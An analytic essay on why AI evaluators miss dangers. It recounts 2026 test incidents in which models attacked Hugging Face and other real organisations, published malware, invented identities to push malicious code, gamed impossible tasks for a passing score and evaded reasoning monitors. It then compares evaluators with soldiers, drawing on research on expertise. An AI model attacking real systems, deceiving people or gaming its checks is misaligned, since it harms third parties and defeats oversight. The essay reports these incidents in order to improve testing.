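In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models had attacked real targets during such tests. The table draws on an OpenAI technical report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its September follow-up, and AISI's *Incident Report*.

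| Tester | What the test was for | What models did outside it | What the testers had assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Measuring whether a model can find and exploit software flaws | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | The models couldn't reach the open internet or each other |
| Anthropic | Measuring whether a model can break into a fictional company's network | Broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents | The test machines had no internet connection |
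| AISI | Comparing a new practice network with an existing one | Took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations | Models would use the internet only to download tools |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between July 11 and 13, while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, agents (models that work through many steps on their own) attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety groups, investigate.

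Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and they seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts, so the details of the agents' behaviour are less certain than the fact that the attack happened.

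Anthropic's tests ran on systems built by an outside company. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. In one incident, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 test runs. In August, it found a fourth in a set of runs that the first search had missed. That incident had gone unnoticed since January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

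AISI, a government body, ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, a model went beyond the exercise. In the most serious case, it invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

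### Evidence that the testers' assumptions were out of date

AISI comes closest to admitting that its judgement was outdated. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also gave the models no instruction against deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave safely.

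AISI's figures suggest the choice of model mattered. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. If those five were mostly older or weaker, a set-up that was safe enough for them had become unsafe for Mythos 5. However, the nine runs aren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used.

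Both companies had also concentrated their defences elsewhere. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models in internal use and on training runs, which it considered the highest risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April, but says "What this work missed was evaluations". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote on X, in a post quoted by Axios in July, that a capable model with harmful aims would do damage during training or internal tests, before any release. Testers who assumed the danger begins at public release would have looked for it too late.

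Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack had surprised her. One person's surprise is weak evidence, but AISI also said it hadn't anticipated how far the models would go.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, three runs would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem, so the earlier tests missed it because they lacked this scenario rather than because they had too few runs.

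### Evidence for ordinary mistakes

Mistakenly leaving an internet connection open is a fault regardless of which model is running. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic changed its mind in September. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The set-up mistake gave the model an opportunity, but doesn't explain why it kept going.

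Even so, Anthropic didn't regard these as new kinds of failure, because it had described milder versions in earlier model reports. The scenario may also have been missing from the start, as Base64 is for a detector that never learned to recognize it.

OpenAI had several warnings. By late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity made an internal service unavailable. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, one day before the events that led to the attack. The leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the messages.

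Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on the warnings. OpenAI knew of the behaviour by July, so better communication between teams might have prevented the attack. But outdated assumptions may also explain the decision on June 27. If agents had never attacked anything outside a test before, odd traffic from a hacking exercise would have looked like part of the exercise. Inexperience may also have influenced the decision, since even an experienced company can have a newcomer on call.

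A mistake can do little harm until an assumption about the model becomes outdated. For example, an open internet connection does little harm until a model is able and willing to attack something through it.

Researchers could estimate how much each cause contributed by comparing several generations of models in runs where somebody had left internet access on by mistake. If older models attacked real systems as often as newer ones, the mistake would be enough to explain the incidents. If only the newer ones did, the change in the models would matter more. Anthropic's fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem wasn't limited to that summer's newest models.

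The testers' explanations need some caution. A developer has a reason to blame a faulty set-up rather than a faulty model, and any tester would rather say that the threat changed quickly than that staff ignored an alert. Anthropic's revised account is more credible than its first partly because it makes the company's model look worse.

### Less time, limited access and expensive tests

Testers also face problems that would make them miss dangers even if models never changed. In the July article, Axios reported that outside testers have days instead of weeks and often share a single connection to a new model, which quickly reaches its usage limit. They can't run large tests before release, so they are more likely to miss rare behaviour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay its measurements or force it to skip some models.

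Replacing an old test can be expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one that would require models to exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's head, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. The test starts to go out of date once the software makers fix the flaws or somebody publishes them.

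Outside testers also depend on the companies they assess. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR said the review didn't change its conclusions, but it also said the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

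Evaluators can get more access. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's report, published in November, covered unreleased models and drew on interviews with employees. But METR was studying the company's research, not checking one model before release, so the report doesn't show that the usual testing periods have become longer.

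Even a brief test remains relevant for months if the model stays the same. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that companies normally freeze a model's parameters before testing and releasing it, so the test describes the model until the next update. A model that kept learning from its users could drift further from its test results every day. For example, if users who objected to a refusal usually had a good reason, the model might gradually learn to refuse less often, even when the user's reason was bad. The essay says that leading models don't yet learn this way on a large scale.

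### Models that recognise a test

Chan also told Axios that models are learning to tell when somebody is testing them. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, a good result may show only that it recognised the test. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about its test environment.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. But if later models misbehave much less, METR will worry that they have learned to hide it. A fall in detected misbehaviour could mean either that training has worked or that evaluators are missing a larger share of it. METR thinks that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which is true, which a normal test before release doesn't provide.

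The Anthropic incidents involved the opposite confusion. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. One of Anthropic's new monitoring programs reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness. When Anthropic tried it on the incidents, it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

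Tests of newer models have the same difficulty. In simulated versions of the incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The newer models may be safer, but the result doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

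### What the testers changed

OpenAI stopped the hacking test and all use of the research model behind most of the attack. It tightened the isolation of its test systems and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. In August, many projects involving its most capable models were still on hold until they met stricter security rules. Safety research had priority to resume.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time and is adding monitors that can block actions during a test. It is also checking that exercises can be solved by the intended route and searching past tests for similar behaviour. It has arranged to work with METR on an outside review.

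Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training. Before resuming tests with outside partners, it asked them to follow new rules:

1. Keep tests off the internet by default, and verify this before each one.
2. Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test starts.
3. Make sure that the exercise has a solution.
4. Tell the model what it may and may not do, instead of only describing the environment.
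5. Monitor the model throughout, and stop the test if it goes out of bounds.

Most of these changes guard against set-up mistakes and would have been sensible with older models too. The second rule also helps with outdated assumptions, because it requires checking the barriers against the abilities of the model about to be tested rather than those of earlier models.

Anthropic also added the impossible exercise to its regular tests, which fills a known gap. Like any fixed test, the exercise could go out of date. The company expects that other gaps remain.

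Testers may need to learn from each other's incidents to find those gaps sooner. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's replicas drew on incidents at other companies. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to record such cases systematically and to let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from before and after them.

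## Where the comparison with soldiers holds and where it fails

The argument from soldiers to AI evaluators has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Military units have their heaviest casualties when they are new to a deployment.
2. This happens because the enemy has changed since they trained.
3. AI evaluators stand in the same relation to attackers as soldiers do to an enemy.
4. Therefore, new evaluators do worst on threats that have changed since their training.

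### How well the premises hold up

New units probably have higher casualties, but nobody has measured the difference well. The Vietnam study covered few large firefights under experienced commanders, and the Army doesn't seem to have published its figures for Iraq.

The claim that a changed enemy causes the early losses has much less support. A Vietnam battalion that got a new commander in the middle of its tour was still fighting the same enemy. The fighter pilots provide better evidence that training against the wrong opponent gets pilots killed, but that evidence comes from comparing the Navy with the Air Force, not new pilots with veterans. It therefore doesn't show that outdated training is why newcomers suffer most.

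Like soldiers, evaluators learn from past examples and then face an opponent who adapts. But unlike soldiers, detectors and fixed tests don't learn while in use.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. If outdated training explained all the early casualties, newcomers would do worse only because their knowledge was out of date. A veteran returning from a year's leave would do as badly as a recruit who had trained a year ago. That would support the weak reading, that anyone does worse against changed threats. The strong reading also requires that experience helps people cope with threats they have never seen.

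### Risk that falls and risk that rises

Soldiers in a war zone learn from the enemy they are fighting, so their risk should fall with time. A detector that nobody retrains is at its best on its first day and then gets worse. A simple formula covers both:

m(t) = b + a × (1/2)^(t/h) + g × t

Here *m*(*t*) is the miss rate after *t* months on the job, and *b* is the miss rate of an experienced evaluator with current knowledge. Inexperience adds *a* percentage points at the start, and practice halves this amount every *h* months. Changes in the attacks add *g* points a month for anyone who doesn't learn about them.

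The figures below are invented, with b = 5%, a = 10 points, h = 2 months and g = 1 point. Inexperience doesn't affect the detector, so its a is zero. For the person who keeps up with new attacks, g is zero. All three start with up-to-date training.

| Miss rate (invented) | First day | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person who keeps up with new attacks | 15% | 10% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
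| Detector that nobody retrains | 5% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 17% |
| Person who practises but doesn't hear of new attacks | 15% | 12% | 11.5% | 12.3% | 17.2% |

The person who practises without hearing of new attacks improves for almost four months, then gets worse, and by the end of the year is missing more attacks than on the first day. A manager who stopped measuring after four months would miss this decline and think the training had worked.

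The Army's handbooks on the first 100 days offer help when soldiers' risk is thought to be highest. A detector's most dangerous days are usually the last ones before an update, so a company that watched it most closely in its first 100 days would be checking it when it least needed checking.

People who test AI models also have to start again more often than soldiers do. A soldier arrives once per deployment, but every new model may have weaknesses that no tester knows about. Testers keep their general skill from one model to the next, but what they learned about one model's weaknesses may not apply to another. If they get only a few days with each model, they may never get past the early stage of learning about it.

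### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop reliable intuition only if the environment is regular enough that cues they can notice indicate what will happen next, and if they have long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise appears only under certain conditions.

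Some nurses in newborn intensive care units could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it. Infections have early signs, which a nurse can learn by seeing many sick infants. By contrast, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because events that far ahead are too complex to predict.

Kahneman and Klein count warfare among the environments where people can develop skill, despite its uncertainty. This fits the Army's account of soldiers in Iraq learning to notice when a street was unusually empty. But when a threat changes, some of the old signs become useless, and if attackers suddenly switch to a new kind of attack, an evaluator may have few signs that still apply.

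Soldiers often get rapid feedback. A patrol that misses a bomb may find out within seconds, and the rest of the unit can learn from the mistake even if the soldier who made it dies. But the feedback is inconsistent, because skipping an inspection usually has no consequences.

How much feedback evaluators get depends on their job. A red-teamer who tries a jailbreak sees almost immediately whether the model has answered, but gets no feedback about weaknesses that nobody looked for. Practice should therefore help red-teamers more with the attacks they already try than with choosing which weaknesses to look for.

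People who review conversations for signs of misuse may get misleading feedback. Suppose a reviewer misses 20 attacks in a month and wrongly blocks 20 harmless messages. If ten of the blocked users complain and only one of the missed attacks comes to light, the reviewer will seem to be too strict far more often than too lenient, although the two errors were equally common. A sensible person would respond by blocking less, which would let more attacks through.

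The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that teach the wrong lessons "wicked". His example is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease and confirmed his predictions. A detector that retrains on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes in a similar way.

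Evaluators can get better feedback if their managers plant known attacks in the day's work, as airports do with pictures of weapons in baggage scans. The planted attacks have to be recent, though, or the evaluators will get quick, clear feedback on threats they no longer face.

### Knowing where the skill ends

Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and warn that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends.

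Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. A veteran red-teamer's confidence that a new model is safe is therefore weak evidence. The red-teamer's record of judging earlier models when they were new would be more informative.

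Klein emphasises the more encouraging finding that real experts can often tell when a case is abnormal. Some physicians realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease and deliberately search for the cause. An evaluator with the same ability could notice that a conversation was odd and look more closely, even without recognising the new attack. Researchers could test for this by mixing a new kind of attack into ordinary conversations and asking newcomers and veterans to mark any conversation that seemed unusual, even if they couldn't say why.

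### Does expertise make people rigid?

Experience might also make people worse at dealing with change. *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010) calls this cognitive entrenchment and defines it as "a high level of stability in one's domain schemas". A schema is an organised body of knowledge, such as a red-teamer's idea of what a jailbreak looks like. Dane suggests that schemas become stable partly because experts use them so often. But he argues that rigidity also depends on a person's working environment and focus of attention, and that experts can avoid it.

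*Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes two experiments that closely resemble the case of a changed threat. In one, accountants read about a new tax law that disallowed some standard business deductions, and the experts were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. In the other, researchers changed the bidding rules in bridge, and expert players had more trouble adapting than novices.

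The bridge experts still played the changed game better than the novices, but by a smaller margin. If evaluators are like bridge players, change will hurt veterans' performance more than newcomers', which contradicts the strong reading, but a company would still be better off with the veterans.

A third well-known experiment now looks unreliable. In 1995, Hecht and Proffitt asked people to draw the surface of the water in a tilted glass, which should be a horizontal line. Waitresses and bartenders did worse than people who didn't serve drinks for a living, supposedly because they were used to judging liquid against the rim of the glass. Another team found the opposite two years later. Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, repeated the study, recruiting servers at Munich's Oktoberfest. The 200 experienced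 people in the analysis were off by an average of 9.2 degrees and the 170 inexperienced ones by 9.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tenney and colleagues point out that Dane and several other researchers had cited the 1995 result without mentioning the 1997 result that contradicted it.

The best evidence for rigidity comes from chess. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, asked strong players to find the shortest win in a position with two solutions, a famous checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Every player saw the famous checkmate first and then looked for something quicker.

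| Players | Found the shorter win | What other experts predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grandmasters | 100% | not asked |
| International masters | 50% | 86% |
| Masters | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 59% |

All the players who missed the shorter solution found it when the researchers moved one piece so that the famous checkmate no longer worked. The familiar answer had lowered these experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. Lack of effort doesn't explain the difference, because players who failed had searched about as long as those who succeeded, typically less than ten seconds.

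The weaker players in this experiment saw only the version without the famous checkmate, so the results don't show that beginners would have done better than experts on the harder version. Among the experts, the most skilled were also the least rigid. Bilalić and colleagues found the same trend in a second experiment with more ordinary positions.

They also object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, at which nobody is yet an expert. Whether this matters for AI evaluation depends on the kind of change. If attackers invent a technique unlike anything before it, a veteran red-teamer is like the bridge player. If an old jailbreak still works but the model also has a new and more serious weakness, the veteran is more like the chess player, because the familiar jailbreak is a real finding and gives the veteran no reason to keep looking.

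In chess, removing the familiar answer solved the problem. A red team could try banning known jailbreaks for part of each exercise. The chess players' poor predictions suggest that veterans may not think they need such a rule.

In *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment*, Phan and Ngu (2021) reply to Dane that fixed habits can be useful because they save mental effort. This is plausible for familiar attacks, where a routine leaves more time for difficult cases. But their paper is theoretical and doesn't show that habits help when the threat changes.

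Feeling like an expert may be enough to make people inflexible. Scientific American's *Why Too Much Experience Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which some participants felt like experts after a general trivia quiz. They were less willing to leave a poorly performing investment fund, although the quiz had nothing to do with investing. If this applies to evaluators, a newcomer with an impressive title could become inflexible before gaining any experience.

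### Copying what one evaluator has learned

A company can install an updated detector everywhere within hours, but a veteran's knowledge is lost when the veteran leaves unless someone has recorded or learned it. Detectors therefore have a large advantage over soldiers when the right response to a new attack is already known.

But copies also share their weaknesses. If two people each miss 20% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of attacks will get past both. Two copies of a detector that misses 20% will both miss the same attacks. In practice, people who trained together will share some blind spots, so a second person will help less than in this example.

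Detectors also need people to watch them. Kahneman and Klein say that replacing human judgement with an algorithm makes sense only if changing conditions are unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete, a requirement that is hard to meet when attackers adapt. Kahneman and Klein recommend continuous human supervision but note that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. A team that relies on a detector for a year may therefore be slow to notice when it stops working.

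### Casualties and miss rates

Casualties depend on a unit's skill, but also on how often it patrols and how hard the enemy attacks. The Army couldn't send new and experienced units against an identical enemy to see which lost more men, but an AI company can give new and experienced staff the same 200 attacks and count how many each group misses.

This makes the question easier to answer for evaluators than for soldiers. But a set of known attacks contains only those somebody has already found, and test results don't measure harm, since missing a test prompt harms nobody. Casualties are a measure of actual harm, though a poor measure of skill. The harm from missed attacks also depends on the attackers' efforts, just as casualties depend on the enemy's.

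### What evaluators could borrow from armies

One reasonable idea is to have outgoing and incoming teams work together for a few weeks. This could help whether the newcomers lack practice or up-to-date knowledge, since the outgoing team could correct their mistakes and show them the latest attacks.

Working side by side may not be enough, because skilled people often can't explain how they do their job. The nurses who recognised infections couldn't at first say what they had noticed. Researchers identified the signs by asking them about particular infants, and some of the signs were not yet in the medical literature. The researchers then used their findings to write a training programme for new nurses. An outgoing red-teamer could similarly go through specific discoveries and explain what prompted each attempt.

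The veterans could also pass on their habits. To limit this, the newcomers could spend a few days attacking the model before learning what the veterans had found.

The benefit of an overlap is unproven for AI evaluation. A company could test it by randomly assigning new teams either an overlap or only written notes, then giving every team the same familiar and recent attacks. Results would come slowly, because a company that replaces four teams a year would have only four to compare that year.

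The other idea is to practise against current opponents, as the Navy did at Top Gun. A similar approach works for detectors, since weekly retraining kept misses low in the jailbreak data. It is unproven for human evaluators, but seems likely to help if the practice attacks are current, unlike Red Flag's simulated defences.

An AI company could build its practice set from attacks it has recently caught. But its defences can already detect those attacks, so it would also need examples from outside researchers, other companies and its own red team.
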